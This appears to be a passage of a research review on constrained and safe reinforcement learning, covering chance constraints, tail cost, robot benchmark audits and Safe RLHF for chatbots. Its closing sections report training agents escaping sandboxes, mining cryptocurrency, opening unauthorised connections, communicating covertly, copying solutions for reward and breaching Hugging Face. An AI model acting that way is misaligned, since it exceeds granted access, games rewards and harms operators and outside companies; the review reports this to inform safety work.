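$$P\left(\sum_{t} c_t \le d\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here δ is the maximum share of bad episodes the designer will tolerate. With δ at 5%, A fails and B passes. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) argue for a discounted version of this constraint in energy systems, transport and finance, where limiting the average doesn't limit the probability of a rare overload or failure.

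A stricter version limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, which Geibel and Wysotzki defined as risk in 2005. Wachi, Shen and Sui found this constraint mainly in control theory (*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). With a limit of 10%, A now passes and B fails.

Chance constraints are harder to optimise under than limits on average cost. A policy's expected cost depends only on how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, so linear programming can solve a small problem with a limit on expected cost. The probability of a bad episode also depends on how unsafe steps are grouped. Over 100 episodes, ten unsafe steps in every episode give the same average as 100 unsafe steps in ten episodes and none in the rest, but only the second pattern breaks a limit of 25 per episode.

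One workaround is to limit the average number of unsafe steps so tightly that the probability of having any must also be small. Wachi and colleagues call this kind of substitute a conservative approximation. It is far too conservative for policy A, because the expected number of unsafe steps is 10 while the true probability of having any is only 0.1.

Lu and Yi calculate the probability directly by keeping track of the remaining budget. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability of overspending from state s at step h, with b units of budget left. If the policy takes action a there, then

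$$q(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; q\big(s',\, b - \text{charge}(s,a),\, h+1\big)$$

When the agent has to learn the transition probabilities, the algorithm uses the most pessimistic ones that are consistent with the data. Lu and Yi proved that the amount of data this requires grows roughly as

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\big((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon\big)^2} + \frac{1}{\rho^2}\right)$$

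where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable shortfall in return and ρ is a safety margin. The ε term has the same form as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the stricter constraint need not take much more data. But the result covers only problems with a finite number of states, a simulator that can start from any of them, and a planner that can solve the resulting problem, which may take very long. Safety Gym's robots meet none of these conditions.

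A chance constraint also ignores how bad the bad episodes are. If A's ten bad episodes cost 1,000 each, its share of episodes over the limit would still be 10%. The tail cost, or CVaR, does count this. Tetteh and Fleming sort the costs of 100 test episodes from lowest to highest and average the last ten:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

They call a policy *tail-safe* if this tail cost is no higher than d. A tail-safe policy also meets the limit on average cost, and at most nine of its 100 episodes can exceed the limit. But a single episode can still exceed it by a lot. If the worst episode costs 150 and the next nine cost 10 each, the tail cost is 24.

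### Limits on every episode and every step

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, wanted the limit to hold with probability one. They argued that landing a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be enough, and that a car which stays in its lane "on average" could cause a catastrophe. Their constraint is

$$P\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t \le d\right) = 1$$

Policy B meets the undiscounted version of this limit and A doesn't.

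Their method gives the agent its remaining budget z as an extra input. The budget starts at d and changes after each step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, a budget of 25 falls by 1 with each unsafe step. Once it drops below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step instead of its usual reward. Because the agent has a record of the cost it has run up, which an ordinary agent lacks, it can become more careful as the limit approaches. The method changes only the environment, so it works with any learning algorithm, and an agent trained with many starting budgets can later follow any of them.

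In theory the penalty has to be infinite, but a real agent has to train with a finite one, so it meets the safety limit only approximately. Sootla and colleagues proved that the solutions approach the infinite case as the finite penalty grows. In CRAX, a method of this type met even the limit on average cost in only a quarter of cases.

A *per-state constraint* drops the budget and applies a threshold ξ to every step:

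$$P\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad\text{for every } t$$

Wachi and colleagues connect this form with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where researchers want safety to hold during learning too. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is another example of this form. The threshold can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. If any unsafe step breaks the threshold, both A and B fail.

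*Reachability* methods look at the worst moment that lies ahead. They need a function c(x) that is positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones, such as the radius of a danger zone minus the robot's distance from its centre. The value of a state is then the smallest worst violation that any behaviour can achieve from there:

$$V(x) = \min_{u}\ \max_{\tau \ge t}\ c(x(\tau))$$

where u is the sequence of actions. If V(x) is positive, a violation is already unavoidable. Hans and colleagues called such states supercritical in 2008.

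This definition contains no task, so researchers have to add one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, do so with a second budget z for the task's own expense l, such as energy:

$$V(x,z) = \min_u \max\left\{\max_{\tau \ge t} c(x(\tau)),\ \int_t^\infty \gamma^{\tau-t}\, l\, d\tau - z\right\}$$

The smallest z that makes V(x, z) zero or less is the lowest expense at which the agent can do the task without ever being unsafe. Neural networks learn jumps badly, and V(x, z) avoids the jump that the ordinary value function has at the border between states where the agent can still stay safe and states where it no longer can. Wang and colleagues assume that each action has only one possible result. If results depend on chance, the worst moment ahead may be bad whatever the agent does, which was also the problem with Heger's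 worst-case criterion.

### Survival

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to the idea of a budget itself. A budget makes sense for fuel, but a limit on the force in a walking robot's joints isn't something the robot should save up and spend later. In their method, every violation may end the run, as far as the agent's reward is concerned. The probability of continuing after a step with cost c is

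$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$$

The algorithm multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by α. The constraint requires the run to survive to a randomly chosen step with at least a given probability. If λ is very large, the first violation ends the run, so surviving to the end of an episode means having no violations.

With λ at 0.2, an episode survives with probability 0.82 if it has one unsafe step, 0.14 if it has ten, and almost zero if it has 100. Policy A therefore survives about 90% of its episodes and B only about 2%. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same average cost as A but survives only 14% of the time. So this definition favours policies that concentrate their violations in a few episodes, whereas tail cost penalises them.

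The survival rate also doesn't reflect costs added after survival has become impossible. If A's bad episodes cost 1,000 instead of 100, its average cost rises from 10 to 100 while its survival rate stays at 90%. Milosevic and colleagues proved that the average cost can grow without limit while the survival rate stays the same, and identified a special pattern of violations for which the survival rate does determine the average cost.

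Their main test was a simulated human body with 90 muscles, where a violation meant a poor gait rather than an accident. The best policies matched human walking for 62.9% of the gait cycle, compared with 64.6% for an earlier method, and reached that level after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. Results on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks were mixed. In a task where a car presses buttons, one version of the method either exceeded the cost limit or earned very little reward, depending on λ. In the Goal task, neither version met the limit after a million steps, but one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3 and a return of 18.1. Milosevic and colleagues state that the method discourages unsafe actions but doesn't prohibit them.

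### The case for an average

These definitions can't all be ranked from lenient to strict. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in 5% of its episodes and 0 in the rest passes a chance constraint with δ at 10%, although its average cost is 50. A policy that keeps every episode's total cost within the limit passes an almost-sure limit on the total, but it still fails a chance constraint on any violation if too many of its episodes contain one.

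Wachi and colleagues sorted seven common safety formulations into those that limit an expected value and those that must hold with probability one, with the chance constraint on unsafe states between them. Within each group, one per-step formulation covers the others. For example, an almost-sure limit on total cost is the same as requiring each step's cost to fit within the remaining budget, which is the idea behind Sauté RL. They also showed that a limit on expected total cost amounts to a limit on the expected cost of each step. This result is less useful than it sounds because the per-step limit depends on how much cost the policy has already incurred, so a designer can't write it down beforehand.

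Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually lower the reward, and they recommend choosing the formulation to fit the application. Most algorithms still limit an average.

The main reason is that averages can be added together, so a Lagrangian method can subtract a weighted cost from the reward. This lets researchers reuse methods that already work with large neural networks. None of the stricter definitions is as convenient, although those used by Sauté RL and the survival method come close.

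An average is also easier to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes contain a violation, a tester needs about 300 episodes in a row without one. Lowering the limit to one episode in a million raises that number to about three million, and no number of test episodes can show that the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

The last reason is that an agent that knows nothing can't avoid its first mistake. Methods that guarantee zero violations during learning therefore start with some knowledge. Sootla and colleagues note that work based on control theory often assumes partial knowledge of the environment and a safe initial policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that the agent always has a safe policy available, but the proof assumes that it starts with a set of such policies. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026)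 proves that its algorithm commits no violations after an initial phase of estimating the environment, during which its policies may be unsafe. The total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training continues, which is a good result for a system that will run for years, but not if the first accident is fatal.

These are good reasons to train with an average but much weaker reasons to report only an average, since anyone who has recorded 100 episode costs can compute the tail cost with one line of code.

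### An audit of the worst episodes

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming did this for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks: PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, the easier and harder constrained versions of Safety Gym's Goal task, and PointButton1, the easier button task. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a new layout for each episode and no random noise in its actions. The limit was 25. SAC-Lagrangian is the method with a memory that Tomilin and colleagues tested in CRAX.

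| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ limit | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
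| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |

None of the results in the table is tail-safe. A tail cost of 455 means the robot spent nearly half its time doing something unsafe in its worst episodes.

CPO on PointGoal1 is the clearest case of a policy that looks safe on average. Its mean cost of 19 is within the limit, but its tail cost, the mean over the worst ten of 100 episodes, is 139. Those ten episodes account for almost three quarters of the total cost, and the other 90 average less than 6. CPO also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9, while three other algorithms had returns above 25.

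However, only CPO's row in the table meets the limit on average cost. The other eight also fail this ordinary test, so they aren't evidence that it misses anything. A later experiment in the same paper, in which the robot pushes a box, adds two more examples. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, and another method had 20 and 204. In both cases, nearly all of the cost came from the worst ten episodes. Both policies earned almost no return.

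Tetteh and Fleming also trained for only a million steps, a tenth of what Safety Gym's experiments used for the same robot. With more training, some of these averages might well have come down to the limit, as happened in Milosevic and colleagues' runs on the Goal task between one and three million steps. It's less clear what would have happened to the tails.

Underestimating the cost is one likely reason that algorithms with a limit of 25 settle at 50 or more. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that the costs CPO and the damped Lagrangian method from 2020 predicted during training were consistently lower than the true averages over 1,000 episodes.

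The reason is a selection effect. Suppose that ten actions all lead to a future cost of 30, and the agent's estimates are off by up to 5 in either direction. The lowest estimate will be about 26. An agent that tries to reduce cost picks the action with that estimate, so it tends to underestimate the cost of the actions it chooses. Gao and colleagues counter this by storing unsafe states in a memory and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them, and they report far fewer violations during training. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues worked in much the same way.

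### Tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail under control on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 38 training runs and four kinds of stricter constraint:

1. A network predicts whether a violation lies ahead, and the agent pursues reward only where it expects none.
2. The agent sees its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
3. The penalty responds to the tail cost of the last ten training episodes instead of the mean.
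4. The cost network predicts a whole distribution of future costs for each action, and the agent pays for the upper end of it.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return on PointGoal1 fell to about zero, while the tail cost stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two kinds tested also had almost no return, with tail costs between 200 and 420.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie where the task requires the robot to go. That would explain why a robot that gives up on its task loses return, but not why its cost still has a high tail. The tail is probably high because a robot that has learned to do very little sometimes drifts into a danger zone and stays there, collecting a cost of 1 at every step. This fits their finding that cost built up over long stretches in the worst navigation episodes of another method.

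Locomotion was different. Tetteh and Fleming tested four of the simulated robots that must keep below a speed limit. Their own method, OQ-SAC, predicts a distribution of future costs, penalises the worst quarter of it, and explores actions that might turn out to be both rewarding and cheap. Each cell gives return and then tail cost:

| Robot | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
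| HalfCheetah | 2,868, 0 | 3,255, 597 | 3,146, 581 |
| Hopper | 877, 1.0 | 1,164, 97 | 517, 18 |
| Ant | 2,656, 0.9 | 2,909, 6.1 | 171, 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617, 10.7 | 1,273, 6.8 | 551, 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run with the first three robots and in four out of five runs with Walker2d. On the cheetah, it cut the tail cost from nearly 600 to zero while reducing the return by only about a tenth. On four navigation tasks, it did no better than the other methods, with tail costs between 204 and 468.

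The special features of OQ-SAC don't seem to explain its success. On the cheetah and the hopper, a version that penalised the mean of the predicted costs was just as safe, and so was a version without the special exploration. In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both robots when Tetteh and Fleming lowered its training limit from 25 to 10 or 5. All versions of OQ-SAC use a fixed penalty that they set for each task, between 20 and 30 for the walking robots and between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation. Researchers originally turned to constraints partly to avoid setting such penalties by hand.

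### Why the walking robots did better

Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every cheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes yielded almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes yielded high rewards, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

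This is partly true by definition. A policy can't be tail-safe unless at least 91 of its 100 test episodes are within the limit, so frequent safe episodes are also a requirement for success, not only a cause of it. The return of those episodes is more informative, because it distinguishes tasks where the robot can be both safe and successful from tasks where it is safe only when it does nothing. It doesn't explain why tasks differ in this way.

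The tail was controllable in every locomotion task and none of the navigation tasks. The simplest guess is that speed limits are easier to obey, as Ji and colleagues' results had suggested, but the experiments can't confirm this because any other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

To separate the possible causes, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of danger zones in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number:

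| Danger zones | Return | Episodes within the limit | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

No setting was tail-safe, not even the one with a single danger zone. The tail cost generally rose with the number of zones, but the run with two zones was an exception. That robot earned nothing, and although 94% of its episodes were within the limit, the other 6% were so bad that the tail cost was over 100. Each setting was run only once, so the two-zone result may be bad luck, and Tetteh and Fleming don't claim a systematic effect.

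### Training for zero violations

Wagner and colleagues set a harder target than tail safety. Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, aims for policies that never have a violation:

$$P\big(c(s_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t\big) = 0$$

This applies to the finished policy only. They assume that training takes place in a simulator, where accidents do no harm.

Since costs are never negative, the condition is equivalent to an expected cost of zero, so in principle CPO could solve the problem with d = 0. In practice, CPO would then spend most of its time on recovery steps, which ignore the reward. Wagner and colleagues constructed a small example in which this fails. In a robot version of it, the goal lies across a narrow bridge and the robot can't yet walk straight. The quickest way to reduce falls is to cross less often, so CPO trains the robot to avoid the bridge, and the robot never learns to cross safely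 by walking straight.

SB-TRPO asks for less at each update. Let c* be the lowest cost that the algorithm could reach in one update, given how far it may change the policy. The new policy must satisfy

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c^*\big)$$

With β at 0.75, a policy with a cost of 40 that could get down to 30 only has to reach 32.5. The algorithm can use the remaining room to earn more reward or to practise walking straight. Wagner and colleagues proved that, for problems with finitely many states and exact calculations, the policies approach zero cost, where that is possible, and the best return among zero-cost policies. With neural networks, they have a guarantee only for small enough steps.

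They compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms, all with a limit of zero, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They measured the share of episodes without any violation, and a *safe reward* that counts the return of an episode as zero if it contains a violation. These are some of the results for the harder Goal task with the Point robot:

| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward | Mean cost |
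|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 18 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 | 88 |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise, since the safer methods earned almost no reward or negative reward. But it had a violation in about one episode in three. Its mean cost of 18 would meet the usual limit of 25, even though the episodes with violations must have had a mean cost of about 56. None of the policies in the table meets a requirement of zero violations.

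Results were much better on easier tasks. SB-TRPO had no violations in 98% to 100% of episodes with the two speed-limited robots and on the Circle task, compared with 66% to 79% on the four tasks with goals or boxes, where no method came close to perfect safety. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding further safeguards when deploying such a policy.

Raising the other algorithms' limit from 0 to 15 made their policies clearly less safe on the easier tasks and hardly increased the reward. On the harder tasks, the reward rose modestly.

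### Long violations and short ones

Apart from discounting, all of these measures ignore when violations happen within an episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker argue that one long stay in a danger zone is worse than several brief visits with the same total, and that brief visits teach the agent more about where the zone's boundary is. Their argument is reasonable for heat or radiation, but much less so for collisions, where a single step can do all the damage.

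Their measure, EMCC, applies to training and not to the finished policy. The algorithm collects episodes in batches. For each batch D, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divide it by the episode's length, and keep the highest value:

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{\text{longest run of unsafe steps in } \tau}{\text{length of } \tau}$$

They then average the worst 10% of batches in each third of training. A value of 0.5 means that in those batches the worst episode had a violation lasting half its length.

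Five algorithms were tested on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a simple task created for the study in which an agent tries to get close to a point inside a forbidden circle. WCSAC is a variant of SAC-Lagrangian that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, hardest level | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
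| Circle2D, hardest level | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Safety-Gymnasium Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Safety-Gymnasium Circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but WCSAC kept making long incursions until the end of training, which the cost rate alone doesn't show.

The other pair is harder to interpret. By this measure SAC-Lagrangian explored more safely than TRPO-Lagrangian, but it had about twice as many unsafe steps, and its final policy had an average cost of 182, compared with 75 for TRPO-Lagrangian and a limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian's better score may be partly due to batch size. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on this task and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode. The same effect puts CPO at a disadvantage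 in the Circle2D comparison, so its better result there is probably real.

A policy that ignores the constraint can also have a low value. On three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take the shortest path, straight through the forbidden circle. Crossing it took about nine of the 50 steps, nearly twice the limit of 5, yet TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values of any algorithm late in training, around 0.2. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading the measure together with the average cost.

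Dividing by episode length does solve one problem in CRAX and other suites, where a robot can keep its cost low by falling over early. On the hopper task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost in the first third of training than a SAC method with a different kind of penalty, but its episodes were also much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76, because it was speeding for most of the short time it stayed upright.

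## Constrained training of language models and agents, 2023 to 2026

Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that an algorithm that learns a reward from human judgements could learn a cost in the same way. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), part of the Peking University group that also built Safety-Gymnasium, tried this on a chatbot. They trained its language model to give helpful answers and used a Lagrangian method to limit how harmful those answers were.

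Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But a single preference has to cover both help and harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so the person choosing the better answer must weigh helpfulness against harm.

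Dai and colleagues collected the judgements separately:

1. An annotator checks each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime, and marks it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. The annotator ranks two answers to the same prompt by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

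Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harm, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. So judging the two separately made their task a little easier.

The cost model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score C(x, y), which is positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Part of its training treats the following as the probability that an annotator would label the answer harmful:

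$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}}$$

A cost of 5 then corresponds to a probability above 99%, and a cost of −3 to about 5%. These figures are rough because the model is also trained to fit the rankings.

### An episode of one answer

An episode here is one answer to one prompt. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward and cost come after the last token. Dai and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work.

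They wanted every possible answer to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

R is the reward model's score, and the average is taken over both prompts and answers. The limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The learned penalty works as in PPO-Lagrangian. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, had already applied that method to the same chatbot.

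Unlike in Safety Gym, costs here can be negative, so a limit on their average doesn't even restrict how often a very high cost can occur.

### The 2023 experiment

The chatbot was Alpaca-7B, a small open model that readily gave harmful answers. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the chatbot. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from the latest version.

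On the group's own test prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer it to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness.

This large improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also added new data. Two comparisons from the first round are more informative. Ordinary RLHF, using one overall preference for each pair of the same answers, made the chatbot more helpful but reduced harm much less than constrained training did. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and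 penalties of 1 and 2 still did worse than the learned penalty, as judged by the language model GPT-4.

The limit applies to the cost model's scores, which are an imperfect measure of harm. In the second and third rounds, the cost model correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or harmful.

Safe exploration was hardly an issue because a harmful answer during training reaches only the people who label it. Dai and colleagues mention regular meetings to relieve these annotators' stress, but their method addresses the harm a finished chatbot might do.

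### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng, Guo and colleagues objected that a model can meet an average limit by making some answers extremely safe while others remain harmful, which they called "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 is within a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful.

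The cost model makes this worse. An answer with a cost of −5 already has less than a 1% chance of being harmful, so lowering its cost to −10 makes almost no difference to the user, but the five-unit reduction is enough to offset a harmful answer to someone else.

Peng and colleagues tested the objection on prompts for which Alpaca's average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. After further training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers were still harmful, presumably because the algorithm does not raise the penalty when the average is within the limit.

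Their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, ignores negative costs and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] = 0$$

This amounts to a limit on every answer, for the same reason as in Wagner and colleagues' later work on robots. In the example above, the rectified costs average 2.5, so the model fails.

In each update, RePO trains on harmless answers for helpfulness alone, so it doesn't reward the chatbot for making a safe answer safer. For harmful answers, it adds a penalty that grows with the harm in each batch and never falls. Peng and colleagues capped the penalty to keep training manageable, so in practice RePO discourages harmful answers without ruling them out.

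They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a 2024 method that also limits the average but does without reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
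| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Llama trained with Safe RLHF is the best evidence for the objection. Its average cost was far below the limit of 0, but 23% of its answers were harmful. RePO reduced that share to under 9% and made answers slightly more helpful than the starting model's, whereas Safe RLHF made them less helpful.

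RePO still fell well short of its target. GPT-4, which judged answers to a partly different set of prompts, rated about 30% of RePO's answers unsafe. The cost model's figures are probably too favourable, because the same cost model had guided the training. The comparison on Alpaca is also a little unfair to Safe RLHF, because it used Dai and colleagues' first-round chatbot rather than their much safer final version.

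### Later versions of the limit

Other researchers changed the limit in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and seeks a guarantee that holds with high confidence. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) drops the average and compares all the costs of the new model π with those of a reference model. At every cost level t, the new model must satisfy

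$$P\big(C_{\pi} > t\big) \le P\big(C_{\text{ref}} > t\big)$$

Extremely safe answers can't offset harmful ones under this rule, because it applies at each level separately. The method can also put more weight on the worst answers, much as a tail-cost limit does. But its standard is relative to the reference model, so if 1% of that model's answers are severely harmful, 1% of the new model's may be too.

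Some successors aim mainly to make training simpler. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF must train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computing. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and weighs reward against cost as the chatbot writes each answer.

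Researchers still use Safe RLHF's original set-up. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm under Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, with reward and cost models from the Peking group. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) adapts Safe RLHF's way of learning a cost to robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium.

### Did training move into the real world?

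Recent work on robots gives little support to Ray and colleagues' expectation that training would move out of simulators. *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, applies a Lagrangian cost limit to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, but trains them inside a learned model that predicts the effects of their actions, so mistakes during training do no physical damage.

Developers train language-model agents by letting them write and run code on real computers. The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what the agent can reach. It has the same purpose as the barrier around a factory robot arm that OpenAI described in 2019.

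One sandbox failed during work on ROME, an agent built by an Alibaba-backed team. According to the technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

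The agent tried to reach internal systems, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. It did all this without being prompted to, and its tasks did not require it. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) also reports that this happened during training.

The logs are good evidence that the agent did these things, because they show it starting the tool calls. They are weaker evidence of why it did them. The report attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but it is unclear how mining could have raised the agent's reward. The account of the incidents also omits how often they occurred and includes no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning.

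In response, the developers sorted the problems into categories, built tasks with hidden security traps, and produced example runs in which the agent avoids the traps. They used these runs in later training.

A cost limit would probably not have prevented the first incident, because the developers had not anticipated this kind of behaviour and so would not have given it a cost.

### OpenAI's training runs in 2026

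OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger case, which involved training runs for several research models that began in May and June 2026. Many of the environments gave agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. The agents found ways to reach the internet and communicate through a shared internal service. Their heavy use made that service unavailable on 4 July, although OpenAI was also running evaluations around that time.

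OpenAI found that agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as one run progressed, and that training reinforced these attempts. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and earned a high reward. Unauthorised communication also increased during training. OpenAI believes this began with tasks on which agents were allowed to cooperate.

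Unlike Leike and colleagues' agents, which lost reward when they fell into the water, OpenAI's agents gained reward by breaking the rules, so further training made the problem worse. The flawed reward caused this harm while the agents were still learning.

The best-known incident happened during evaluation in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models from the earlier training runs was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks of real systems during tests before release. Safety Gym's cost rate would not include any of these incidents, because they happened outside training.

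The forecast by Ray and colleagues therefore came true for software agents, but they had expected developers to choose real-world training. These developers meant to keep their agents isolated, and the agents reached the outside world anyway.

### What developers do about it

Most other reports describe cheating, which does less damage. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents looked up existing solutions during training, so its developers hid the files' history and blocked most network access. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar restrictions and an agent that looks for loopholes before training starts. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents probed their sandboxes in 25 environments. In one of these, a hacking exercise, they did so in 23 of 146 sessions. The developers found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

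*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, states that its access controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds a monitor that reviews each run during training and corrects the reward if the agent seems to have succeeded through a forbidden shortcut. This is closer to constrained learning, but the monitor assesses each run separately and sets no budget for violations.

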